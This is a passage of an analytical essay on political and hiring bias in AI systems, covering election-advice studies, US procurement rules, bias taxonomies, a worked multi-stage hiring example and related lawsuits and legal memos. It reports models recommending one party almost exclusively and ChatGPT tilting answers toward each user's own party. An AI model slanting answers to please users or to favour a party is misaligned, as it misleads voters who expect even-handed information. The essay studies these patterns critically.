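The first answer is better, but the second wins because its lower approval rate is 55%, compared with 35% for the first. The size of the groups makes no difference, so if only 2% of the population doubted the science, their approval would count for as much as everyone else's.

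Stray could answer that more doubters might approve if they read an accurate account of their reasons. That is possible, and it could be tested. Stray also offers the rule only as a default for cases where we lack more specific knowledge, and admits that it won't always give an ideal result. We have such knowledge about the climate. But then somebody has to decide which questions go to the survey, and people who lose that decision will see it as the real bias. The best a developer can do is probably to split the question, stating plainly what causes climate change and using the survey for what governments should do about it.

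### What the US government requires

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

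*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. The document is memo M-26-04, by Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Agencies have to write the two principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. They also had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the rules.

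Every vendor has to supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, usually called a model card
- guides for users
- a way for users to complain about biased answers

An agency can ask for more if it needs to, including the hidden instructions the developer gives the model, the content its filters block, and the results of tests for bias. It can also ask which parts of the training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. Where possible, it should not demand secrets such as the model's weights.

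The requirements don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there too. Agencies that use a model under a free open-source licence are also exempt, but should still check the model against the principles. The requirements don't cover AI that a contractor uses for its own paperwork. The memo lapses on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

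These are mostly requirements to disclose. Agencies don't have to run any particular test, and there is no score that a model must reach.

### Can truth-seeking conflict with neutrality?

In theory, truth-seeking and neutrality are compatible. A true statement about the climate isn't a partisan judgement just because one party's voters are more likely to doubt it. Truth-seeking offers little guidance on whether abortion is wrong, so a model can answer that question neutrally.

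The conflict is more likely to come from enforcement. Suppose an official reports that a model's answer about the climate is ideological, and the vendor replies that it is true. The agency decides who is right, and it can end the contract if the vendor won't correct the problem. The vendor can avoid that risk by having the model add that opinions differ, but this would make the answer less truthful.

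The ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgements also covers less than it seems to. It is close to what Patten calls neutrality of aim, so it does not cover a model that leans left only because its training text did. A developer who deliberately gave a model a party line could argue that the line was "readily accessible" because the company had published it, but the model would still be partisan. Fisher and colleagues would class such a model as transparent, which they count as an approximation of neutrality but a poor one for fairness.

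### What models write when nobody tells them which side to take

The Swedish election study, which found that most models stayed near the political middle, shows how much such findings depend on the method. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 of their 107 issues from online questionnaires that match voters with parties, so they knew where all eight parties in parliament stood on each one. They asked for three versions of every text: one arguing for the proposal, one arguing against it, and one that was neutral.

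Another language model then scored each text from +2, for texts that gave only arguments in favour, to −2, for texts that gave only arguments against. For example, Grok wrote 74 usable texts in response to neutral requests about introducing a third legal gender. Eleven scored +2, one scored +1, 25 scored 0, 17 scored −1 and 20 scored −2. Its average was therefore

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

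Here are some of the proposals where Grok differed most from the other five models, which were Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and GPT:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

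The first two proposals point in opposite political directions, and Grok took the conservative side both times. The other models on average wrote in favour of both, so they seem to have been supporting whatever proposal they were given. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals when the request was neutral. One reason may be that some of the requests classed as neutral were not very neutral. For example, one of those in the study asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

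Chalmers University of Technology quotes Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, as saying that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be more in line with his own political views. If that is why Grok's texts differ, an American agency that wanted to buy Grok would have to consider whether someone had intentionally encoded a judgement in it.

The finding that models are close to the middle should also be read with care. Bruinsma and colleagues measured the average distance between a model's scores and each party's positions, which were always −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that scored 0 on every issue would be 1 point from a party that agreed with a proposal and 2 points from a party that completely agreed. So a model that writes balanced texts will look closest to the party with the mildest answers, whichever side they take. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. The Social Democrats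 were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable.

A model can also score 0 without writing neutral essays. One that wrote 40 fierce essays in favour of a proposal and 40 against it would get the same score as one that wrote 80 balanced essays, but the people who received the fierce ones wouldn't find them neutral.

The political center also differs from country to country. In a similar study in the United States, all the models leaned towards the Democrats.

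### Paired requests

One popular test of neutrality is to make the same request for each side, such as an essay in favour of a wealth tax and another against it, and compare the results. Vought mentions such prompt pairs as a bias test that agencies may ask vendors about.

The Swedish data allow a rough version of this. On average, Grok argued in favour 93% of the time when told to, and against 97% of the time when told to. For GPT the figures were 83% and 98%. By this standard Grok was the most even-handed of the six models and GPT the least, almost the reverse of the result for neutral requests.

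The comparison is rough because arguing for a proposal isn't the same as arguing for the left or the right. The labels also came from a language model, and the researchers had not finished checking them against human judgements. But the two results don't contradict each other, just as a barrister can argue equally well for either side and still have strong opinions. Paired requests test whether a model will help people on both sides, not what it writes for someone who hasn't chosen a side.

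### Models that have to choose

A test of American elections gave much more dramatic results. The Taiwanese news article *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林承志, 2026) reports that a research team called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 elections. The team told the models to give one name and not to hedge. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times per election.

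| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers that named a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Of these, for the Democrat | 1,082 (97%) | 86 (8%) |
| Of these, for the Republican | 29 (3%) | 952 (92%) |

The percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. Across all answers, GPT chose Democrats 75% of the time and Grok chose Republicans 66% of the time.

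Convovo required the models to recommend a single candidate, which arguably ruled out a neutral answer. The test still shows that each model has a lean, because the question mentioned no political preferences and a model without a lean would presumably have chosen a mixture of Democrats and Republicans.

It doesn't show how strong the lean is. Suppose a model considers the Democrat very slightly better in every race and always names the candidate it considers better. It will choose the Democrat 100% of the time. A fanatical model would get the same score. This may be part of the reason why models that seem moderate when they write essays look like party activists when they have to pick a name. (The models and the countries were different too.)

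The lean also appeared only under certain conditions. Convovo queried the models through the interface that software developers use, but the team says the ChatGPT and Grok chat apps refused to answer the same question. When Convovo then turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, we can't tell which one made Grok refuse.

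The sources a model finds through search may also affect which party it recommends. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports on an experiment during Japan's election in February 2026. When voters' stated policy views were left-leaning, five AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers traced the results to which sources the models could access. If that is right, a party could gain votes by putting its policies where chatbots can read them. A model could then favour that party without its makers having any view about Japanese politics, and looking for a political opinion inside the model would not reveal the cause.

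### The same question from different people

The models in these tests could not draw on earlier conversations with the person asking, but a chatbot may remember what an ordinary user has told it before. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) examined the effect of this memory just before the American midterm elections. The Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each person's own account was used to ask the same political questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

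Two language models from different companies then rated how far each answer favoured the Democrats (down to −3) or the Republicans (up to +3), without knowing whether memory had been on. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from chance. If two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, then memory accounts for 0.1 points. (The 0.5 and 0.6 are invented, but the effect they found really was about 0.1 points.)

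ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. One Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

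A shift of 0.1 on a seven-point scale is small, and the results are preliminary. But a slant towards each user's own party is easy to miss. If ChatGPT moved 80 Democrats 0.1 points towards the Democrats and 80 Republicans 0.1 points towards the Republicans, the average shift would be zero. A test from a blank account wouldn't find the slant either. Such a slant breaks uniform neutrality and comes closer to reflective neutrality, though ChatGPT's memory was presumably not designed for that.

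It would also be hard to detect by asking people whether they approve. A Republican who gets an answer that leans Republican will probably think it fair. Stray's definition requires people on both sides to judge the same answer, so a survey would have to show Republicans the answers that Democrats received, and vice versa.

Bias in the language models used as judges should have little effect on this comparison. If both judges are slightly left-wing, they may rate a balanced answer as +0.3. But they will presumably make much the same error with memory on and off, so it should mostly cancel out when the researchers subtract one rating from the other. The same error would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to know whether ChatGPT's answers were neutral overall.

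None of these measurements of slant tests whether the answers are true, so a perfectly balanced answer about a nonexistent election would score 0 for slant. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites an October 2026 Washington Post investigation which found that chatbots sometimes invented electoral races or misidentified candidates.

### Opposite slants in the same market

If GPT and Grok do lean in opposite directions, one might hope that they balance each other. This is the idea behind neutrality through diversity, which Fisher and colleagues derive from the theory that good ideas win in a free market of ideas. In 2025 they thought AI did not yet have such a market, because most models leaned liberal. Convovo's results suggest that models now lean in at least two directions.

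But opposite slants cancel out only if people hear both. If nine million people asked GPT whom to vote for, one million asked Grok, and everyone got a recommendation at the rates Convovo found, about 88% of the recommendations would be for Democrats. If people instead chose a chatbot whose slant matches their politics, the recommendations might be more evenly split, but most users would hear only what they already believe. And as Fisher and colleagues point out, people can't correct for a system's slant unless they know what it is, and few developers tell them.

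## What would an account of bias across all levels require?

Whether the opposite slants of two chatbots cancel out depends on who uses each one. Biases within a single organisation can also cancel out or build up. A recruiter who favours women can offset a model that marks them down, while a recruiter who shares the model's preference will add to its bias. An account of bias therefore has to explain how biases combine, as well as list where they can enter.

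### How researchers classify the sources

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from people and institutions that were biased before the system existed, such as managers who underrate women. Technical bias comes from design choices and the limits of the technology, such as the hiring model's single weight for employment gaps. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in conditions its designers didn't expect, such as when a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh drives in another city.

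Harini Suresh and John Guttag go through the making of a model step by step in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021). They list seven sources:

- historical bias, an unjust past that the data record accurately
- representation bias, when people are missing from the sample
- measurement bias, from poor proxies or readings that are wrong for one group
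- aggregation bias, from using one model for groups that need different ones
- learning bias, when the training objective makes results worse for some people
- evaluation bias, when the test data hide a problem
- deployment bias, when people use a model for something it wasn't designed to do

Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, complain that attempts to deal with bias concentrate on data and algorithms. They sort about 50 named biases, from groupthink to feedback loops, into three categories: systemic (also called institutional), statistical and computational, and human.

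In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) start with the standard that a biased system departs from, then cover the stages of development and possible remedies. Their example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades may disadvantage them in a way that a model that predicts second-year grades would not. The first-year model could benefit these students if the university used it to offer extra help instead of to decide admissions.

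The most recent account, by Ferrara, contrasts statistical approaches to fairness, which test a system's results, with structural ones, which look at the connections between people. For example, a route-planning program might keep a whole city's traffic moving and still ruin the shops in one neighbourhood by sending everyone around it. An auditor who checked each route separately would find nothing wrong.

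| Classification | Divides bias by | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | When it arises | Explaining how a system can become biased after it has passed its tests |
| Suresh and Guttag | Step of development | Telling developers where to look |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Institutions, numbers or people | Drawing engineers' attention to causes outside the model |
| Fazelpour and Danks | Standard, then stage | Separating statistical complaints from moral ones |
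| Ferrara | Results or connections | Finding harms that no single decision reveals |

These classifications are mostly compatible. The managers' low ratings of women are a preexisting bias, a measurement bias and a human bias. But the company can't work out from these labels how many more women it would hire if the managers rated them fairly.

The account would also need to explain how biases interact, as well as identify every source. Fazelpour and Danks point out that an unjust decision can come from a biased algorithm advising an unbiased person, from an unbiased algorithm advising a biased person, or from bias in both. Suppose a model recommends women at 0.8 times the rate of men, and a reviewer then accepts the recommended women at 1.25 times the rate of the recommended men. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, men and women end up with equal chances. If the company repairs only the model, women will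 have 1.25 times the chance of men. An accurate list of both biases wouldn't show this effect. Schwartz and colleagues recognise the problem and want researchers to study how biases strengthen or weaken one another.

### Three stages that each pass

Now suppose all the biases favor the same group. A company has a rule that excludes people with long gaps in employment, a model that scores the other applicants, and a human reviewer who makes the final choice. A thousand people apply from each of two groups, A and B. At each stage, 50% of the remaining applicants from group A get through, but only 40% of those from group B.

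| | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Pass the job rule | 500 | 400 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pass the model | 250 | 160 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Pass the reviewer | 125 | 64 | 0.8 | 0.512 |

Each stage has a ratio of exactly 0.8, so each meets the American four-fifths guideline, under which agencies treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. The whole process has a ratio of 0.512, well below the guideline. For three equally skewed stages to have a combined ratio of 0.8, each would need a ratio of about 0.93, the cube root of 0.8.

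Suppose the company fixes any one stage, so that both groups pass it at the same rate, and nothing else changes. It will hire 80 people from group B instead of 64, and the ratio will rise from 0.512 to 0.64, a gain of 0.128. The gains from fixing each of the three stages separately add up to 0.384, or 48 people, but the whole gap is 1 − 0.512 = 0.488, or 61 people.

The other 13 are people whom more than one stage would stop. At each stage, 40% of group B get through, and another 10% would get through if the stage treated them like group A. If the stages work independently, the numbers are as follows:

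| What the company would have to fix | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| One particular stage | 3 × (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4) | 48 |
| Two particular stages | 3 × (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4) | 12 |
| All three stages | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 |

The employer can truthfully tell each of the four people whom both the rule and the model would wrongly reject that the rule made no difference, because the model would have rejected them anyway. It can also truthfully say that the model made no difference, because the rule had already excluded them. But each of them would have got the job if the company had treated them like members of group A throughout.

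An audit of each stage would therefore miss most of the problem. The vendor could publish an honest report showing that its model meets the guideline, and so could whoever trained the reviewers. The American guidelines deal with part of this by telling agencies to look first at the whole selection process, and to examine the separate stages if the whole fails. An agency that did so would discover the 0.512. It would then examine the stages and find none below 0.8. (The guideline is only a rule of thumb. With this many applicants, a court that relied on statistical significance might still find evidence against each stage.)

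Auditing only the total would also be a mistake, as the reviewer who favoured women shows. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair overall result doesn't excuse an employer whose test unfairly excluded people at an earlier stage.

### Five requirements

The example suggests that an account of bias across levels should contain:

1. a stated standard for each level, and another for the whole
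2. the causal paths between levels
3. a way to divide a disparity among the levels
4. a prediction of what each intervention would change
5. a rule for who answers for what

**Standards.** Without stated standards, people at every level can truthfully report that they found no bias. In the hiring company, managers believe their ratings are honest, developers check that the scores match the ratings, and recruiters check that their decisions match the scores. Developers and recruiters each use the previous stage's output as their standard, so nobody compares anything with the quality of the women's work. The whole process needs its own standard because it can fail even when each stage meets the standard set for it.

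**Causes.** The pass rates in the table don't show what the company should fix, because different causes could produce the same rates. Suppose the company repairs the model. If the reviewer was judging people independently of the model's scores, the company will hire 80 people from group B. If the reviewer passed fewer of them only because the model had given them lower scores, the repair will fix both stages, and the company will hire 100. Suppose instead that the company drops the rule about gaps. If the model rejects everybody the rule used to exclude, the company will still hire 64 people from group B.

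Tracing causes is harder than comparing rates. Fazelpour and Danks note that a university might have to find out whether a student's gender has been a cause of success, not only whether it predicts success. Decisions can also affect later data, as when the people a company hires become training examples for the next version of its model.

**Shares.** Dividing the disparity among the stages seems the hardest of the five requirements to defend. If the company fixes the stages one after another, the first repair adds 16 people, the second 20 and the third 25. The stage fixed last therefore appears to contribute most to the disparity, although all three are equally skewed. One solution is to average over every possible order, which gives each stage 20⅓ people. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what several people have produced together. Ferrara's test for unequal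 treatment also uses it.

The average is a reasonable convention, but it adds no information to the list of possible repairs. Telling the vendor that its model is responsible for 20⅓ missing people might suggest that repairing the model would bring back that many, when it would bring back 16. A court that has to split damages between a vendor and an employer needs some such division, but for other purposes, reporting what each repair would do alone and how much depends on several repairs together is more informative. So I think an account should specify how much of a disparity is joint, but need not assign all of it to somebody.

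**Predictions.** A complete causal account would imply what each repair would do, so checking its predictions is partly a way to check the causes it proposes. Predictions should still be a separate requirement because anyone can draw arrows between boxes labelled "society", "data" and "model" without predicting anything that could turn out to be wrong. If the company expected to hire 80 people but hired 64, it has misunderstood how the stages are connected.

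A prediction also has to allow for people changing their behaviour. Fazelpour and Danks describe a university that gives extra help only to students below a certain average, which gives some students near the cutoff a reason to get worse grades. This effect couldn't be seen in the old records, because students had no such reason before.

**Responsibility.** Someone can cause part of a disparity without having to answer for it. The reviewer in the example does as much damage as the model, but may be a junior employee following instructions. A workable rule is that whoever controls a stage answers for that stage, and whoever combines the stages answers for the total. Under this rule, the employer would answer for the 13 people whom no single repair would help, because it decided to use all three stages.

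This rule fails where nobody put the whole together, as with the many employers that used one vendor's models in the Stanford hiring study. It must therefore also require anyone in a position to see the combined effect to look for it and report it. That gives the vendor a duty without blaming it for every rejection. This resembles the forward-looking responsibility that Young's followers propose for structural injustice.

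### How the law divides the levels

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which Schwartz and colleagues summarise. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse than similar people because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a policy that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group.

A manager who rejects women because they are women commits disparate treatment, and so, arguably, does an employer whose model lowers applicants' scores for being female. Disparate impact covers more of the bias that comes from institutions. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones, though neither was significantly related to how well people did the job. The Supreme Court ruled that the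 law forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer meant no harm.

A disparate-impact case about race or sex now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

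The word "particular" is a problem in the three-stage example because the worst figure is for the whole process, not any one practice. The statute allows a court to treat a whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. Here they can be separated easily, so an employer with good records might be safer than one whose process can't be separated.

Under disability law, by contrast, an applicant may have a claim if a test screens them out because of a disability, or if the employer refuses a reasonable adjustment, as Schwartz and colleagues explain. Equal pass rates for disabled and non-disabled people wouldn't rule out such a claim. For example, a speech-analysis program could pass both groups equally often and still reject everyone with a stammer.

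Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates bias at the data level. It applies to high-risk systems, which include most AI that employers use to select job applicants. Developers have to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers have to take particular care where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happened with police patrols. They may also process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, which answers the common excuse that a company couldn't check for racial bias because it didn't record anyone's race.

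Article 10 covers data, not the job rule or the reviewer, so a developer could comply fully with it and its customers could still end up with a ratio of 0.512. Other articles of the Act require human oversight and place duties on the organisations that use these systems. But a company could fulfil each duty without calculating the combined effect.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin to apply to hiring systems on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

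### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit now depends on how to separate a vendor's contribution to alleged discrimination from an employer's. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, and the applicants in the lawsuit added a claim of sex discrimination this year.

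The court reasoned that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignores everyone above a cutoff, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't responsible. Workday would be in the same position if it only applied criteria that the employer had chosen. But Mobley alleges that Workday's AI takes part in the decision by recommending some people and not others. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The judge postponed deciding how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms.

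It may not be possible to divide a disparity cleanly among its sources. Mobley alleges that one tool can observe that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday says that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI. If the allegation is true, the disparity requires both a prejudiced employer and a tool that learns from the prejudice. Removing either would remove the disparity, so the gains from the two repairs would add up to more than the whole disparity, whereas in the three-stage example they add up to less.

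On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse the applicants' request for a class action and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features or to nearly 500 that hadn't.

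This is the right kind of comparison, because it addresses what would happen without the AI. But most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Suppose that a feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 2% to 1.6%. An older applicant who sent 100 applications would expect 98 failures without the feature and 98.4 with it. Applicants' own accounts couldn't reveal that difference, even though older applicants would be losing a fifth of their interviews. A useful comparison would need the interview rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

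The applicants may not be able to get those rates. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that in May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the applicants hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. A further ruling in July found that Workday doesn't possess the data. The court also held that Workday could keep its own bias tests of one feature secret, because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice. The applicants therefore lack the model and the test results, which Workday has, and the records they need to prove a disparity, which are held by hundreds of employers.

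The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. It will hear both of Workday's arguments on March 9, 2027. A judge has let claims under California law go ahead because the company is headquartered there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

### The federal memo against disparate impact

On June 9, 2026, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Those guidelines contain the four-fifths rule.

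The Office of Legal Counsel's advice, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), makes a serious argument against holding employers liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so the safest course for employers facing such liability is to adjust the results by race, which is itself discrimination. In New Haven, Connecticut, white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city risked a lawsuit whether it used the results or discarded them. It discarded them, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was illegal.

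The memo therefore interprets the law as forbidding only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It proposes that an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A worker would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. The worker would also need evidence of an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

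Demanding a cause and an alternative is reasonable, and both resemble requirements in the list above. But the demand works badly when two practices would each exclude the same people. The employer could defend its rule by saying that its model would have excluded them anyway, and defend its model by pointing to the rule. If a court accepted both defenses, it would hold nobody responsible for excluding them.

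The standard of intent also fits software poorly. People wrote Duke Power's requirements, and a court could investigate their motives. A model trained on past hires may have learned to mark people down for a pattern of employment without anybody knowing. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues that the old question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires still works for AI. An employer can answer it without using quotas or proving anyone's good intentions. The question won't decide every case, because a job-related test can still have a less harmful alternative.

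The memo doesn't bind courts or private citizens. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that it doesn't change the statute, and workers can still sue. The memo is about Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers race and sex, so it doesn't directly address Mobley's age claim, which rests on a different law.

Federal agencies, however, are moving away from enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department presents the opinion as helping to carry out an executive order by President Trump against such liability. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact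 cases.

Testing for bias might now look like evidence that an employer is thinking about race, but not testing leaves the employer open to private lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the memo as complicating the decision about whether to keep testing. If many employers stop, nobody will know the ratios at any stage or the total.

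### Is this too much to ask?

Few organisations could meet all five requirements. Suppose a small company gets 40 applicants from each group instead of 1,000. With the same pass rates, it would expect to hire five people from group A and two or three from group B, a difference that chance could easily produce. It couldn't reliably measure the combined disparity, let alone divide it among three stages. Larger organisations have enough applicants, but the records may belong to several companies that don't want to share them.

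A worse worry is that an employer could use the requirements to avoid doing anything, by insisting that critics trace every cause before it changes a rule. Tobacco companies used demands for more research in the same way for decades.

People in the employer's position often know enough to act before they have a full account. The researchers who studied the American health program tested a better target than cost without first working out how much each cause contributed to the racial gap. The requirements apply to anyone who claims to have explained a disparity, or to have shown that a system as a whole is unbiased. A company that has tested only its model doesn't have enough evidence to claim that the whole system is unbiased.

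Some of the requirements also take little work. An organization can state a standard and decide who answers for each stage without collecting any data. Counting who passes each stage is ordinary record-keeping, and multiplying the ratios takes a minute. An employer that wants to know what its model contributes can switch it off for a random tenth of applications and compare the results, which is roughly how shops test a new web page. Small companies could pool their figures through a vendor or a trade association, though they would have to agree on who may see the data.

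Those measures won't divide a disparity precisely, and they provide little information about causes outside the company, such as why one group has more gaps in employment. An account may have to give a range for the effects of those causes, or state that they are unknown. A company that has only its pass rates can still report that its three stages together give a ratio of 0.512, that it doesn't know how they interact, and that it plans next to test what happens when it drops the rule about employment gaps.
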